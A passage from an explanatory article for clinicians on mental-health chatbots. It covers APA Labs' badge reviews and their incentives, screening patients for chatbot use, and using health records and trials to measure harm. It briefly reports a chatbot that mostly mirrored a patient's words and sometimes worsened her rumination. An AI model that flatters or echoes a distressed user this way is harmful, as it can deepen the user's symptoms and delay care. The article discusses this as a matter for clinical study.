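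The company pays before the evaluation, so the fee does not depend on passing. APA Labs still needs companies to keep applying, which gives it some reason not to be too strict. Some of the experts who helped write the criteria also have ties to the industry. According to APA Labs' *Criteria*, one is a former vice-president of the chatbot company Woebot Health who now serves several digital mental health companies.

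The same FAQ describes the reviews as hands-on but also says that APA Labs "has not independently tested the product". Both can be true if ORCHA does the testing, but a psychologist could easily misjudge how much was checked. APA Labs also says that a badge is not an endorsement, although it tells clinicians that the higher badges help them "recommend technologies with proven alignment to professional standards". A badge gives a product authority, so it is an endorsement in practice, and patients will probably treat it as one.

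Companies must give APA Labs ten days' notice of any update, and a significant change can put a badge "under review". A full evaluation takes about 30 days, so patients could be using a new version for almost three weeks before its evaluation is finished. That is still much better than what happened to NEDA, which says it got no notice before Tessa changed.

The badges can help clinicians choose among purpose-built products. For example, a company press release announced a gold badge for Kai, a chatbot that researchers had tested in a randomised trial with 995 distressed students. The badges are less likely to help with ChatGPT, because OpenAI would have to apply and has little reason to seek approval for a use it does not advertise.

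### What to ask a patient

All these checks concern the product, but even a reply with nothing wrong in it can contribute to harm. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes a published case of a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia who had been stable on medication. He asked ChatGPT for ordinary advice about safety at home and came to believe its generic answers were warnings meant for him. He stopped taking his antipsychotic and relapsed. A rater might well have approved every reply, but a psychiatrist who asked about the conversations could have noticed the problem earlier.

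The Psychological Association already advises clinicians to ask patients about chatbots, but Kahlon and colleagues' review of 32 publications found no validated screening questions. They suggest first mentioning that many people use tools like ChatGPT for mental health support, then asking whether the patient has done so. Clinicians should raise the subject again at later visits and ask both what the patient typed and what the chatbot answered. Torous asks every patient in his practice about chatbot use. Some told him they hadn't mentioned it because they thought it might hurt their clinician's feelings.

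In August 2026, Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues published *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a guide for primary care providers. They advise recommending a tool only when scientific evidence supports it for the patient's particular problem, and never as a substitute for care. They are especially concerned about patients with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe substance use. They also advise clinicians to explain which uses suit the tool (such as practising skills between sessions), check what happens to the patient's data, and record the discussion in the patient's notes.

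The rule about evidence, taken literally, would exclude most recommendations of ChatGPT. But clinicians can apply it only if they know which kind of product a study tested. In their guide, Nadkarni and colleagues cite a 2017 trial with 70 students as evidence for generative AI, but the trial tested Woebot, which Sobowale and Humphrey correctly describe as rule-based.

The guide describes a patient, Ms A, who used a chatbot to cope with stress at work. After six months she had only mild symptoms of depression and anxiety and credited the chatbot. By nine months her anxiety score had risen from 8 to 18 out of 21, a decline that a clinician who checked only at six months would have missed. She felt more isolated from her peers, and she had noticed that the chatbot mostly mirrored her words and sometimes made her rumination worse. Her work had also become more stressful, so the chatbot may not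 have caused the decline.

### How patient records could supply the evidence

Kahlon and colleagues want clinicians to record AI use in a searchable field rather than mention it in passing in the notes. Researchers could then follow users and non-users over time and compare their outcomes. For a fair comparison, clinicians would need to ask every patient about AI use at the start. If they ask only after a patient gets worse, the records will link chatbots to harm even if chatbots didn't cause it.

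Suppose that over six months 2% of non-users and 3% of users have an unplanned psychiatric admission. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800 patients per group

A large health system could manage that without recruiting anyone for a trial.

The difference would be harder to detect if patients hid their chatbot use. If 40% of patients used chatbots but only half of them reported it, a quarter of the recorded non-users would actually be users, and that group's admission rate would rise to 2.25%. The difference would shrink to 0.75 points, and researchers would need about 7,100 patients per group. Making chatbot use easy to report could therefore nearly halve the number of patients needed.

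Such a study could still mislead, because people who are already getting worse may use chatbots more. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing patients who started with similar symptoms. They would also need to know which product each patient used, how often and for what. If clinicians date every entry, researchers can usually work out which model was current and see whether the risk changed after an update.

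Health services also need an AI category in their systems for reporting harm. Inspectors found that Veterans Affairs had none. A report that names the chatbot and includes the conversation, with the patient's consent, would help investigators judge whether the chatbot's replies contributed to the harm. Calculating a rate of harm also requires the number of users, which the intake records would supply, at least among patients.

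Kahlon and colleagues also propose randomised trials of these questions. Some clinicians would screen patients for AI use and briefly explain the technology's limits, while others would do their usual intake. Researchers would then compare trust, adherence to treatment and diagnostic accuracy between the two groups, along with harms such as dependence on the chatbot, psychotic symptoms and self-harm.
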